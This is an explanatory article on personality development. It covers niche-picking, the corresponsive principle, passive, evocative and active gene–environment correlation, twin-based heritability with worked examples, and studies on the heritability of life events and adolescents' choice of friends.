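# Niche-picking and the corresponsive principle in personality development

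## Traits, how they change, and the two claims

Niche-picking is people's tendency to choose or shape surroundings that suit the traits they already have. The corresponsive principle is the claim in personality psychology that surroundings most change the traits that led people into them, pushing those traits further in the same direction. If both hold, small early differences between people can reinforce themselves for decades. Researchers dispute how often this happens and how large the cumulative effect is.

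Psychologists call the influence of a person's traits on the environment they end up in a "selection effect", and the influence of that environment on their later traits a "socialisation effect". For example, a girl who is a little more sociable than most of her class at sixteen might apply at nineteen to sell kitchens rather than enter data, because she likes talking to strangers. The manager might hire her over a quieter applicant for much the same reason. Her sociability has then helped her get the job, which is a selection effect. Daily practice with customers and the commissions she earns could make her more outgoing at thirty than she was at sixteen, which is a socialisation effect.

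Selection and socialisation can each occur without the other. She might have gone into sales because she was sociable and been no more or less sociable by thirty. Or she might have taken the job because her uncle owned the shop, and changed anyway. The corresponsive principle requires both effects, and the job must strengthen the same trait that led her to it. If she chose sales because she was sociable, but the job mainly made her more punctual or made her less sociable, both effects would have occurred and the principle would still be false in her case.

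Noba's *Personality Stability and Change*, a chapter from an online psychology textbook, distinguishes four processes that shape people's environments: attraction, when a person likes the look of a job; selection by gatekeepers such as employers; manipulation, when a person changes the setting once in it; and attrition, when people who fit badly leave or are fired. "Selection" here means only the gatekeeper's choice, while a selection effect, in the sense above, covers all four.

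### What a trait is and how psychologists measure one

The review *Personality Trait Stability and Change* (Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues, 2021) defines traits as "relatively enduring patterns of thoughts, feelings, strivings, and behaviors" that distinguish people from each other. A habit that everybody has to the same degree is therefore not a trait in this sense.

Most researchers group those differences into five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience (curious, inventive), conscientiousness (hard-working, self-controlled), extraversion (outgoing, assertive), agreeableness (cooperative, trusting) and neuroticism (anxious, moody), whose low end is called emotional stability. The saleswoman's sociability falls under extraversion.

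Researchers usually measure personality traits with a questionnaire. *Personality Traits and Further Training* measures the Big Five with eleven items, which people rate on a five-point scale from "fully disagree" to "fully agree". Two of the items, "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable", measure extraversion, and agreeing with the first lowers the score. A scale this short is noisy. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a scale's items are with one another, is ideally 1, but it was 0.66 for extraversion and only 0.35 for agreeableness. Longer scales do better. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* used data from an Australian household survey with 28 adjectives, and alpha was at least 0.74 for every trait. Some researchers also ask people who know the person, and parents answer for small children.

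### Change in the average, in the order and in the spread

Suppose three friends score 2, 3 and 4 on extraversion, and a psychologist tests them again ten years later. If they now score 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the average has risen, but their order and the gaps between them are the same. If they score 3, 2 and 4, the average and the gaps are the same, but the first two friends have swapped places. If they score 1.5, 3 and 4.5, the average and the order are the same, but the gap between the lowest and highest scores has grown from two points to three.

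When people ask whether personality changes with age, most mean change in the average. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) pooled eight long-running surveys from four countries, with 166,971 participants, and compared average trait levels at fifteen and at ninety. At ninety, extraversion was 0.78 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation is roughly a person's typical distance from the average), openness 0.54 lower and neuroticism 0.40 lower, while conscientiousness was 0.48 higher and agreeableness 0.22 higher. Ordinary Americans wrongly expected the Big Five to change less than almost anything else the team asked about, including income and health. The direction of change is debatable for some traits, though. In an earlier synthesis of 92 longitudinal studies, summarised by Noba, extraversion rose with age, especially its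 self-confident side.

Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their place relative to one another. Researchers measure it as the correlation between scores at two times, where 1 means that everyone has kept the same relative standing and 0 means that the early score does not predict the later one. Bleidorn and colleagues put it at 0.4 to 0.6 over ten years and around 0.2 over thirty years or more, with a peak near the age of sixty. Measurement error in the questionnaires lowers these figures. Tucker-Drob and Briley (2017), in *Theoretical Concepts in the Genetics of Personality Development*, compare two syntheses of stability over intervals of about six and a half years. Stability rises from 0.35 in infancy to 0.65 at thirty in the uncorrected synthesis, and from 0.50 to 0.90 in the one that corrects for unreliable measurement.

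A group's average on a trait and the order of people within the group can change quite independently. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed a cohort of medical students over six years. Their average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, and the correlation between their first and last scores was 0.50. Their average extraversion changed by only 0.04 standard deviations, yet the correlation was barely higher, at 0.55. Many students had therefore changed places in extraversion, or at least answered differently, although the average was almost the same.

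The corresponsive principle predicts that the spread of a trait will widen. If outgoing people end up in settings that make them more outgoing, and reserved people in settings that make them more reserved, the differences between them grow. *Personality and peer groups in adolescence* gives the example of impulsive teenagers, who make friends with other impulsive teenagers and encourage one another, so that differences across the whole age group widen. It also makes a stricter prediction, that a peer group should change the traits that led people into it more than the rest of their personality.

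By itself, the claim that traits lead to environments is about where people go, not how their traits change. But it bears on rank order, since people who sort themselves into surroundings that suit them are less likely to lose their rank. Changes in average trait levels are mostly irrelevant to both claims. If everyone becomes a little less neurotic by old age, that is evidence neither for nor against the loop.

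Rank-order stability is a poor test of the corresponsive principle, although it is the figure psychologists report most readily. If the three friends' scores stay at 2, 3 and 4, the correlation between the first and second tests is exactly 1. It is also 1 if their scores spread out to 1.5, 3 and 4.5. We therefore cannot tell from a high correlation whether people's surroundings deepen their traits or hold them in place.

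Whether a socialisation effect widens the spread of a trait depends on who receives it. Suppose new salespeople average 3.5 on extraversion, everyone else averages 3.0, and a few years of selling add 0.2. The gap grows from 0.5 to 0.7. If shy people take the job instead, perhaps because nothing else is on offer, and start at 2.5, the same 0.2 shrinks the gap to 0.3. The job has the same effect on its staff in both cases, but the corresponsive principle holds only in the first, where outgoing people chose the job.

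To see either effect, researchers need to measure people before and after a change such as a new job. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* uses Australian survey data that include Big Five scores from 2005 and 2009 and the job changes in between. Traits in 2005 that predict later job changes point to selection. Job changes that predict traits in 2009, among people who had the same scores in 2005, point to socialisation. Without the earlier scores, selection effects would look like socialisation effects. For example, salespeople are more outgoing than data clerks in 2009, but they may already have been so in 2005.

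### Heritability and the twin design

Neither claim mentions genes, but much of the evidence on how traits develop comes from twin studies, and researchers state it in terms of heritability, the share of the differences in a trait within a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Heritability equals V_G / V_P, where V_P is the trait's variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and V_G is the part associated with genetic differences, so it lies between 0 and 1.

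Heritability describes a population, not a person, and is easy to misread. Steven Byrnes, in *Heritability: Five Battles*, gives the number of arms as an example. Genes build arms, but the heritability of having two arms is low, because few people have a different number, and those who do mostly have it because of accidents. Divorce is heritable even without a specific gene for it, because genes influence personality and looks, which in turn influence marriages.

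The twin design gets at heritability by comparing two kinds of pair. Identical twins share practically all their DNA, and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. The standard model splits the variance of a trait into three parts:

- A, the genetic part (strictly, the part that comes from genes whose effects simply add up);
- C, the shared or "common" environment, meaning whatever makes children from one home alike;
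- E, the non-shared environment, meaning whatever makes even identical twins from one home different, from separate friends and plain luck to errors of measurement.

Identical twins who grow up together share all of A and C, so the correlation between them is r_MZ = A + C (MZ for monozygotic, from one egg). Fraternal twins share all of C but only half of A, so their correlation is r_DZ = A/2 + C (DZ for dizygotic). Subtracting the second correlation from the first leaves A/2, so A = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ) and C = 2r_DZ − r_MZ. The remainder is E = 1 − r_MZ.

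The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* applies this calculation to height, with illustrative correlations of 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins. A is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.80, C is (2 × 0.55) − 0.95 = 0.15, and E is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. In such a population, 80 per cent of the variance in height would be associated with genes, 15 per cent with the homes people grew up in and 5 per cent with everything else.

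For personality, Tucker-Drob and Briley give a heritability of roughly 40 to 60 per cent for each of the Big Five and a shared environment close to zero. Once researchers allow for genes, people who grew up in the same house are about as alike in personality as strangers. If heritability is 0.5 and shared environment is zero, identical twins should correlate at about 0.5 and fraternal twins at about 0.25. Identical twins separated by adoption soon after birth share genes but not a home, and in a well-known Minnesota study they did correlate at 0.50. Tucker-Drob and Briley also report that heritability falls with age, from about 70 per cent in early childhood to 50 per cent in late adolescence and 35 per cent in late adulthood. They add that the early figure may be too high, because parents supply the ratings and may exaggerate how different their children are.

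The results depend on the formula's assumptions. One is that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings just because people know they are identical. Another is that genetic effects add up. Fraternal twins share half their genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of genes, so when genes work in combination, their correlation falls further below that of identical twins than additive effects would produce. For example, correlations of 0.50 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins would give A = 0.70 and C = −0.20, which is impossible because a share of variance cannot be negative. Byrnes thinks that combinations of genes matter a great deal for personality. He also quotes the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer's advice not to obsess over the second decimals of heritability figures, which seems about right.

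More important for the loop between traits and environments, the method can count environmental effects as genetic. If the saleswoman has an identical twin, the twin is probably sociable too, and probably drifts towards similar work and changes in a similar way. The sisters end up alike, and the formula attributes their similarity to A, although working in showrooms contributed to it. Tucker-Drob and Briley describe this as genetic influence through "outside-the-skin" pathways. Byrnes stresses that it is not an error in the method, because heritability covers every route from genetic differences to differences in a trait. If only one sister had gone into sales, through the uncle with the shop, the difference this made between them would count towards E. So a high heritability for extraversion is compatible with a strong loop, a weak loop or none. Geneticists speak of gene–environment correlation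 when people with different genes tend to live in different environments. It can be passive, evocative or active, and niche-picking is the active kind.

### Two uses of "niche-picking"

Many writers use "niche-picking" to mean only choosing or shaping environments that fit, as in the definition at the start. Others use it for a prediction about how those environments will affect traits. Beam and Sharp (2024), in *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, contrast a "niche-picking principle" with the corresponsive principle. Under both, people pick surroundings that match their traits. The exchange between person and surroundings then intensifies those traits under the corresponsive principle, but only maintains them under the niche-picking principle. *Person-Environment Transaction Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*,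 a preprint on the same group of Swedish twins, likewise ties the niche-picking principle to continuity and rank-order stability. "Maintenance hypothesis" would be a clearer name for it, because the corresponsive principle also requires people to pick niches, which makes it odd to describe evidence for that principle as evidence against niche-picking.

Surroundings can affect a trait by maintaining it, which is easy to overlook because the trait does not visibly change. A saleswoman who is as outgoing at forty as at nineteen may have stayed that way because of twenty years with customers, if a silent office would have made her more withdrawn. Tucker-Drob and Briley raise the same possibility for genetic influence, which might fade faster with age if people did not choose their surroundings. Beam and Sharp compared twins within pairs on neuroticism, extraversion and openness, from age 36 to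 91. Twins who differ in middle age should differ more later if surroundings intensify traits, and by the same amount if surroundings only maintain them. The differences mostly held steady or narrowed, which supports maintenance over intensification, but Beam and Sharp also judged that niche-picking of either sort played a small part compared with stable genetic and environmental differences.

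## How genes and environments become correlated

People's surroundings can match their genes even if they didn't choose those surroundings. In 1977 the behavioural geneticists Robert Plomin, John DeFries and John Loehlin divided gene–environment correlation into passive, reactive and active kinds. Their paper was still Plomin's most cited when he wrote *Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Era of DNA* (Plomin, 2014). Sandra Scarr and Kathleen McCartney built a theory of child development on this scheme in *How People Make Their Own Environments* (1983). They called the reactive kind "evocative" and argued that "genes drive experience", meaning that a child's genes influence which surroundings she encounters and what she takes from them.

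### One trait, three routes

Suppose the saleswoman in the kitchen showroom is sociable partly because of her genes. Her parents were sociable too, partly because of the same genes, and often had guests. By the age of two she had both an inherited tendency to enjoy company and plenty of practice at it. This correlation between her genes and her environment is called passive because she did nothing to bring it about. A shy couple's daughter might inherit the opposite tendency and grow up in a quiet house. If an unrelated family had adopted the saleswoman at birth, her home would have matched her genes only by chance.

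A passive correlation requires the same parental genes to shape both the home and the child's trait. Rutter and Silberg (2002), in *Gene-Environment Interplay in Relation to Emotional and Behavioral Disturbance*, point out that the genes that influence how parents bring up their children may not directly affect the child's trait. If a child's parents entertained only because they had a genetic gift for cooking, and that gift had no bearing on sociability, the guests might still make the child more outgoing, but this would not be a gene–environment correlation for sociability.

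Evocative correlation comes from other people's reactions to her. She smiles at strangers from her pram, and they stop to talk. The philosopher Ned Block's *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1995) quotes Scarr and McCartney, who thought it "quite likely" that smiley, active babies get more social stimulation than sober, passive ones. Later her classmates invite her to parties, and the showroom manager takes to her at the interview. Reactions can also counteract a trait. A teacher who makes a point of drawing out quiet pupils gives the most practice at talking to the children least inclined to talk.

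Niche-picking is the active kind of gene-environment correlation. A girl joins the drama club at fourteen and applies for a sales job at nineteen because she likes being among people. Scarr and McCartney thought this the strongest of the three connections between people and their environments. They included what people pay attention to as well as their outward choices, since two children in one classroom can take in quite different things. Their example is a toddler who has just grasped that things have names and demands the name of everything. Her parents may talk to her no more than before, but she now gets far more out of what they say.

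Rutter and Silberg note that the active and evocative kinds overlap in practice. People choose their friends and partners, and their behaviour towards them then brings out particular responses. For example, after the girl chose to join the drama club, the director gave her the lead part.

### Why the mixture should change with age

Scarr and McCartney's main addition to the 1977 scheme was an account of how the importance of each kind of correlation changes with age. Parents decide almost everything about an infant's surroundings, so the passive kind matters most in infancy. Infants do select a little, by attending to some things more than others. For example, one-month-olds look at their mother's face more than at other women's, according to *Nature and Nurture*, a chapter of a university textbook. As children spend more time outside the family and gain a say over friends, hobbies and courses,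 the passive kind should fade and the active kind should grow. The evocative kind should last for life, because people keep reacting to one another's looks and temperament.

Scarr and McCartney wanted this timetable to explain some odd results from family studies. Adopted siblings and fraternal twins became less alike between infancy and adolescence, although they lived in the same home. Identical twins stayed alike, and even pairs raised in different homes were more similar than researchers had expected.

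Two adopted siblings usually share a home but no more genes than strangers do. While their parents choose their surroundings, both get the same visitors, books and rules, which makes them somewhat alike. Once they can choose for themselves, one might go to band practice and the other to the library, and they become less alike. Fraternal twins are more genetically similar than adopted siblings, so their choices diverge less. Identical twins make similar choices and draw similar reactions from other people, so they can each build much the same surroundings even in different towns. Scarr and McCartney attribute most of the resemblance between adoptive parents and their adopted children to selective placement, the practice of matching children to homes that resemble their birth families.

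Niche-picking fits these results, but so does a simpler explanation. Adopted siblings would also drift apart, and identical twins would stay alike, if the influence of the home faded and genes acted on the brain without any help from chosen surroundings. The results are good evidence that the home matters less over time, but they do little to show that niches have taken its place. They also fit intelligence better than personality. Block reports that the IQ scores of adopted siblings hardly correlate by late adolescence. The shared environment has almost no effect on the Big Five, so there is little influence of the home to fade. A growing active correlation should also make these traits more heritable with age, but Tucker-Drob and Briley found that their heritability falls.

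Scarr and McCartney's theory is mostly about selection effects. They accepted that experience maintains and elaborates a trait, but insisted that genes provide the impetus for the experience. The theory therefore covers only the selection half of the corresponsive principle.

### How matching widens the differences

Gene–environment correlation changes how much people differ, and a short formula gives the size of the change. Let P be a person's score on a trait, measured as a distance from the population's average. Let G be the part of that distance that goes with her genes and E the part that goes with her environment, so that P = G + E. Squaring the sum gives G² + E² + 2GE, and averaging each piece over the whole population gives:

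Var(P) = Var(G) + Var(E) + 2Cov(G,E)

Var(P) is the variance of the trait, written as V_P in the first section. Var(G) is the variance of the genetic part and Var(E) the variance of the environmental part. Cov(G,E) is the covariance, the average of G multiplied by E. It is positive if people whose genes raise their sociability tend to have surroundings that raise it, negative if they tend to have surroundings that lower it, and zero if G and E are unrelated.

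The formula assumes that a given environment has the same effect on everyone. If the effect is larger for some people because of their genes, geneticists call this gene–environment interaction and add another term. Plomin distinguishes correlation, which concerns the environments people are exposed to, from interaction, which concerns how they respond to them.

Suppose genes raise sociability by one point for half the children in a town and lower it by one point for the other half. Half the children also have surroundings that raise it by one point, and the rest have surroundings that lower it by one. Var(G) and Var(E) are then both 1, and the spread of the scores depends on which children have which surroundings.

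| Children whose genes and surroundings push the same way | Cov(G,E) | Var(P) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 in 10 (no correlation) | 0 | 2.0 |
| 8 in 10 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 in 10 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The children's genes and the number of lively homes and clubs are the same in the second and third rows, but in the third, the sociable children have ended up in more of those homes and clubs. This raises the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, by about a quarter, from 1.41 to 1.79. In the first row, the town is full of teachers who draw out the quiet children, so the children differ less than they would if they were matched to environments by chance.

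Block takes the same idea from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who called it double advantage and double disadvantage. In Block's example, children with a genetic gift for music tend to have parents who pay for lessons and talk about music at dinner, while other children lack both the gift and the lessons. The two groups therefore end up further apart in musical ability than differences in genes or homes alone would have made them.

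Adoption studies offer a way to detect passive gene-environment correlation. Adopted children's homes do not match their genes, so the covariance is missing and their scores should vary less than those of children who grow up with their biological parents, as John Jinks and David Fulker noted in 1970. A more direct method is to compare the correlation between family environment and children's traits in adoptive and biological families. However, Rutter and Silberg explain that adoption agencies turn away most high-risk homes. Adoptive homes therefore differ less from one another, and a narrower spread of scores among adopted children might reflect a smaller Var(E) instead of a missing covariance.

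Positive covariance between genes and environments can arise without a feedback loop. If a town sorts its children into clubs that suit them, the differences between them widen once. In a feedback loop, children who became more sociable would then move into still livelier company, which would make them more sociable again.

### How chosen surroundings end up in heritability

The twin formula counts the effects of similar niches as genetic (A), as with the saleswoman and her identical twin. It also counts the effects of evocative correlation as genetic, because identical twins draw more similar reactions than fraternal twins do. A passive correlation mostly raises the shared-environment estimate (C), because twins of both kinds share their parents and the guests in their home.

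Suppose that genes acting directly account for one unit of variance in sociability, and that everyone finds a niche that doubles the effect of their genes. A girl whose genes put her one point above average then gains another point from her friends and her job. Doubling the part of the score that follows genes multiplies its variance by four, so that part now accounts for four units. If everything else, such as luck and measurement error, accounts for another four, the total variance is eight.

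Identical twins share the first four of the eight units, so they correlate at 4/8 = 0.50. Fraternal twins correlate at half that, 0.25. The twin formula then gives A = 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.50 and C = (2 × 0.25) − 0.50 = 0, or 50 per cent heritability and no shared environment, much like the real figures for the Big Five. Yet if everyone had the same friends and the same job, only one of the four "genetic" units would remain. The other three are the variance of the niches (1) and twice their covariance with genes (2). Without niches, the total would be five units and the heritability 20 per cent.

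In a second hypothetical population, genes account for four units directly and nobody picks niches. The twin correlations are again 0.50 and 0.25. A researcher who has only these two correlations cannot tell the populations apart, although a programme that changed people's surroundings could have a large effect in one and a much smaller effect in the other.

Plomin, DeFries and Loehlin doubted that anyone could ever fully assess the active and reactive kinds, because that would require measuring every aspect of the environment that might correlate with children's genes. Block concludes that any covariance nobody can measure is inevitably counted in the genetic component. In *The Problem of Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Estimation of Heritability*, Jensen showed that under some conditions more covariance goes with a larger genetic variance, as in the example above. This corrected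 many people's assumption that gene–environment covariance must lower a heritability estimate from twins.

The example is simplified, because people's traits affect their choices wherever those traits came from. A girl who became outgoing because of a lucky friendship at eight will also drift towards the drama club, and if her identical twin had no such luck, the twin may not. The club then widens a difference that did not begin with genes, and the twin formula counts the result under E. Heritability therefore includes only the part of niche-picking that starts from genetic differences, but the loop, if there is one, could just as well start from differences with other causes.

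### The red-haired children

In 1972 Jencks and his colleagues tested what it means to call such effects genetic by imagining a nation that refuses to send red-haired children to school. These children would read badly, and hair colour depends on genes. Identical twins would always have the same hair colour, so both would go to school or neither would, while some pairs of fraternal twins would include one child who can read and one who cannot. Ordinary methods of estimating heritability would therefore "attribute the entire effect to genes and none to environment" (quoted in Lynch and Bourrat, 2017, *Interpreting Heritability Causally*), even though letting red-haired children attend school would remove the effect without changing their genes.

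Everyone in the dispute agrees on these facts, but they disagree about whether the genes caused the poor reading. The geneticist R. C. Roberts argued in 1967 that genes can work through the body's chemistry or through an animal's choice of environment, and that it "matters not one whit" which. Plomin, DeFries and Loehlin replied that in practice it often matters "quite a few whits", especially to anyone who wants to intervene. Loehlin, who wrote that line, added that changing parents' attitudes is very different from tinkering with the ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins.

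Block separates direct heritability, where genes affect a trait through a biochemical process inside the body, from indirect heritability, where genes affect something else, such as hair colour, and the environment's response to it affects the trait. He argues that counting the indirect kind as genetic is a tacit convention that often conflicts sharply with ordinary ideas of cause. Under this convention, wearing earrings was once highly heritable, since nearly everyone who wore them had two X chromosomes. He thinks that researchers who found an indirect effect of red hair would quietly leave it out of the heritability, while leaving in all the unnoticed indirect effects.

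Several geneticists treated the active kind differently. Jinks and Fulker thought that a person's choice of environment follows more or less inevitably from the genotype. Lindon Eaves and his colleagues thought it posed no more of a dilemma than the fact that fast-growing animals eat more. On this view, the girl's joining the drama club is part of how her genes are expressed, while the red-haired child's exclusion is something other people did.

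Lynch and Bourrat, philosophers of biology, object to treating the two cases differently. They imagine a gene that makes some children love the musty smell of books. Those children surround themselves with books, read more and score higher on IQ tests. In both cases a genetic difference alters the child's surroundings, which alter the trait, so they conclude that both effects belong in heritability. The effect of passive correlation does not, because it starts with the parents' genes, not the child's. They accept the awkward consequence that if children bully redheads and bullying lowers IQ, that effect counts toward the heritability of IQ.

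Lynch and Bourrat attribute the discomfort to blame. In experiments by the psychologist Mark Alicke, people read about a speeding driver whose crash was partly caused by something else. They were much less likely to name the driver as the cause when the other factor was a blameworthy person than when it was a tree branch covering a stop sign, although the chain of events was the same. The red-hair story includes a government to blame, while the only candidate in the book-smell story is the child. Lynch and Bourrat also argue that a cause can still be genetic even if a change of environment can block it. Phenylketonuria, a disorder in which the body cannot break down one component of protein, is a textbook genetic disease, even though a special diet prevents most of the harm.

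Their position is more consistent, as long as readers don't read more into "heritable" than it means, but most people outside genetics do. Loehlin's reply to Roberts is more useful for deciding whether traits and surroundings reinforce each other, because that question is about the route by which genes affect traits.

### Children without much choice

Scarr and McCartney argued that most differences between people come from the experiences that their genes lead them to seek and evoke, provided that people have "a rich array of opportunities". Scarr went further in her presidential address to the Society for Research in Child Development, published in 1992. She argued that differences between homes within the normal range have little effect on how children turn out, so parents need only be good enough.

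In 1993, the psychologists Diana Baumrind and Jacquelyne Faye Jackson published objections to the theory. Baumrind, known for her research on parenting styles, argued that an average environment is not good enough. Many children grow up in poverty, with few of the opportunities the theory takes for granted, and even ordinary homes differ greatly in how well they serve children. Jackson wrote about African American children, for whom discrimination closes off schools, neighbourhoods and jobs whatever their talents. She worried that the theory would weaken the case for programmes that help.

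Scarr replied the same year, acknowledging her critics' contributions but keeping the theory. She maintained that it was about people who have a range of environments to choose from, and that she had never claimed it covered children in severe disadvantage or adults with no real choice of work. In a later article with the same main title as the 1983 paper, Scarr (1996) wrote that all children deserve supportive environments, and that besides love they need opportunities to develop their own abilities and personalities.

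Given that condition, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The remaining question is how many people have the choices the theory assumes, and the evidence for the theory is weak on this point. Block notes that adoption studies include few homes from the bottom of the social scale, because agencies do not place children there. So a finding that differences between homes hardly matter may hold for average homes but not for the poorest.

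Discrimination restricts niche-picking and also creates an evocative correlation, as the ban on red-haired pupils does. Block argues that researchers do not estimate heritability in a mixed population of black and white people because black identical twins placed in different homes would both still be treated as black. Any effect of that treatment would make the twins more alike, and the method would count that similarity as genetic.

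If freedom of choice lets genetic differences show, heritability should be higher where people have more freedom. Rutter and Silberg review several tests of this. In Norway, the heritability of educational attainment rose among men as education became more widely available, but not among women. In a study of Australian twins, genetic differences accounted for 49 to 72 per cent of the variance in age at first sexual intercourse among people aged 40 or younger, and for 0 to 32 per cent among those aged 41 to 70, who had grown up under stricter rules. Other comparisons between generations showed little or no change, and Rutter and Silberg call the overall results rather inconclusive. None of these outcomes is a personality trait, so it is still unclear how far poverty or strict rules weaken niche-picking for traits such as extraversion.

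## Evidence that people select and evoke their environments

If people choose their surroundings, or draw reactions from others, partly because of their genes, then their surroundings should be heritable. Researchers test this by treating an environment as a trait in twin studies. They might ask twins whether they have ever divorced, or how many of their friends take drugs, and compare the answers within identical and fraternal pairs. If genes had no influence on these experiences, identical twins would be no more alike in them than fraternal twins.

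In *Genetic influences on measures of the environment* (2007), Kendler and Baker pooled published research on the heritability of environmental measures relevant to mental health. They found 55 independent studies with 265 measures and more than 100,000 assessments, many of them repeated on the same people. The average heritability, weighted by sample size, was 27 per cent. For the 35 measures examined in at least two studies, average heritability ranged from 7 to 39 per cent, and most averages were between 15 and 35 per cent.

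| Measure of the environment | Average heritability |
|---|---|
| Mother's warmth, as her children describe it | 37% |
| Getting into potentially traumatic situations, including combat | 36% |
| Divorce | 35% |
| Stressful events that probably result from the person's own behaviour | 31% |
| Having people to confide in | 31% |
| Friends' deviant behaviour | 21% |
| Stressful events that probably do not result from the person's behaviour | 17% |
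| Support from friends | 17% |
| Mother's control, as her children describe it | 15% |
| Trauma that involves no assault | 7% |

Selection predicts this gap between the two kinds of stressful event, because people can bring a quarrel or a sacking on themselves, but hardly a neighbour's death. The 17 per cent for supposedly fateful events is harder to explain by choice. Some of it may come from differences in what people remember, and some from events that researchers misclassified, such as a car crash that resulted from the person's own driving.

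*Heritability of life events*, a study of adolescent twins and adopted siblings, also found that genes had the largest influence on events that depended on the teenager's own behaviour, accounting for 45 per cent of the variance. Shared environment accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in family events, which a teenager can do little about, and non-shared environment accounted for 57 per cent in the remaining events, which were independent of the teenager's behaviour.

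### Experience or memory

Most of these figures come from people's own reports. An anxious woman may remember two arguments and her cheerful sister none, even if both had the same number. If anxiety is heritable, the number of arguments people report will therefore be heritable too.

Kendler and Baker compared different kinds of rater. The average heritability was 29 per cent when people described their own environment, 26 per cent when someone else, usually a relative, described it, and only 14 per cent when researchers watched people directly or on videotape. Kendler and Baker prefer to explain the lowest figure by the shortness of the observations, typically ten minutes, rather than by biases that twins and their relatives share. A mother's mood on one afternoon is a poor guide to how she has treated a child for ten years, and this kind of measurement error lowers heritability estimates.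 Small samples also make the estimates less precise. In one study of 124 people, observers' ratings gave a heritability of 61 per cent for mothers' attention and zero for their affection.

A single interview has the same weakness as a short observation. In one twin sample, people reported the past year's stressful events at two interviews at least a year apart. About 55 per cent of the variation in personal events was specific to one occasion or was error. Genes accounted for 65 per cent of the stable remainder, or 29 per cent of the total variation (0.65 × 0.45), which is close to the heritability a single interview would have given. Whether a particular year goes badly is therefore mostly luck, but a lasting tendency to have bad years depends a good deal on genes. The stable part of social support had a similar heritability of 45 to 75 per cent, more than twice the figure from one occasion.

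Kendler and Baker also warn that journals may be more willing to publish high heritabilities than low ones, which would make their averages too high. *Genetic influences on environmental factors* reports a still higher average heritability of 49 per cent, with a range from zero to 87. Its 560 participants, adult Dutch twins and siblings, described their childhoods, social lives, leisure and life events. This average is probably near the top of the plausible range because it relies on self-reports and includes the effects of genes in combination as well as their additive effects.

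### Which traits lead to which events

We cannot tell from an event's heritability which traits led to it. Among the candidates, researchers have studied personality most. In a longitudinal study that Kendler and Baker cite, Magnus and colleagues found that extraversion predicted later positive events and neuroticism predicted later negative ones.

Twin studies can test whether genes contribute to such links. If they do, one twin's neuroticism should predict the other twin's misfortunes, and more strongly in identical pairs than in fraternal ones. Researchers followed 338 pairs of adult twins and sorted their life events into positive events, negative events that people could control, and negative events that they could control less. At one assessment, the number of controllable negative events correlated at 0.34 between identical twins and 0.12 between fraternal twins. For positive events,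 the correlations were 0.24 and 0.09. A model with genes and non-shared environment, but no shared environment, fitted the data best, which suggests that genes account for roughly a third of the differences between people in controllable negative events and a quarter in positive events.

People also tended to have the same kinds of events again. With other events held constant, someone who had one standard deviation more controllable negative events than average at the first measurement had about half a standard deviation more than average at the second. The corresponding figures were 0.39 for positive events and 0.27 for less controllable negative ones. This continuity was mainly genetic. Only certain personality traits were linked to events, and only to certain kinds. The influence ran mostly from personality to events, and mostly through genes.

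In another sample, of older adults, uncontrollable events were not heritable. Genes influenced controllable, desirable and undesirable events only among women, and all of that influence overlapped with the genetic influence on neuroticism, extraversion and openness. This supports the theory about as clearly as any result could, although it is odd that it did not appear in men. In late adolescence, genetic differences in constraint (roughly, caution and self-control) contributed substantially to events that depended on behaviour.

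Genetic overlap of this kind is weaker evidence of selection than it looks, because the same genes might make a woman neurotic and, separately, make her describe an ordinary year as terrible. Magnus and colleagues measured the trait before the event, which addresses the objection that the event caused the trait but not the possibility of biased reporting. Sorting events by how much people could control them helps more, because a gloomy memory should inflate reports of both controllable and uncontrollable events.

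### Friends

A girl's genes do not directly affect her friends' behaviour. So if the friends of identical twins are more alike than the friends of fraternal twins, the most likely reason is that the twins chose or attracted those friends.

Kendler, Jacobson and colleagues (2007), in *Creating a Social World*, studied why some male twins had more deviant friends than others from mid-childhood to early adulthood. Genes accounted for about 30 per cent of the differences at ages 8 to 11 and about 50 per cent over the last three age periods. The family environment accounted for less as the twins grew older, and the non-shared environment became more important when they left home. Scarr and McCartney's theory predicted this shift from environments that parents choose to ones that children choose themselves.

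The team interviewed about 1,800 pairs of male twins between 1998 and 2004, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's *Genetic Factors Strongly Shape How Peers Are Chosen* (2007). Six years is too short to follow a boy from age eight to adulthood, so the men must have described much of their childhood from memory. A man who went on to drink heavily may remember his friends as rougher than they were. But researchers who studied 756 pairs of same-sex twins at ages 15, 18 and 21 also found that the genetic influence on having deviant friends increased with age, so faulty memories are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

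Estimates of how heritable friends' deviance is depend on who rates the friends. Kendler and Baker list one study in which the heritability of having delinquent friends in adolescence was 71 per cent when estimated from mothers' reports and 49 per cent from fathers' reports. In another study, the estimate from teachers' reports of friends' deviance was zero. Identical twins may also spend more time together than fraternal twins and so describe the same friends, which would raise the estimate even if temperament had no influence on the friendships.

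In *Personality and peer groups in adolescence*, up to three teachers rated the personality of each of 3,762 twins, and the twins described their own friends, so no one person supplied both measures. Minnesota schools put twins in separate classrooms where possible, so teachers were less likely to rate one twin by contrast with the other. Adolescents with more negative emotion, less conscientiousness and less agreeableness had more antisocial friends and fewer prosocial ones at ages 11, 14 and 17.

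The link was largely genetic for negative emotionality and extraversion, which fits selection. For conscientiousness and agreeableness, the shared environment also contributed. Some homes or neighbourhoods apparently push children both towards poor self-control and towards friends who get into trouble, so a careless boy may have delinquent friends because of where he lives rather than because his carelessness led him to choose them.

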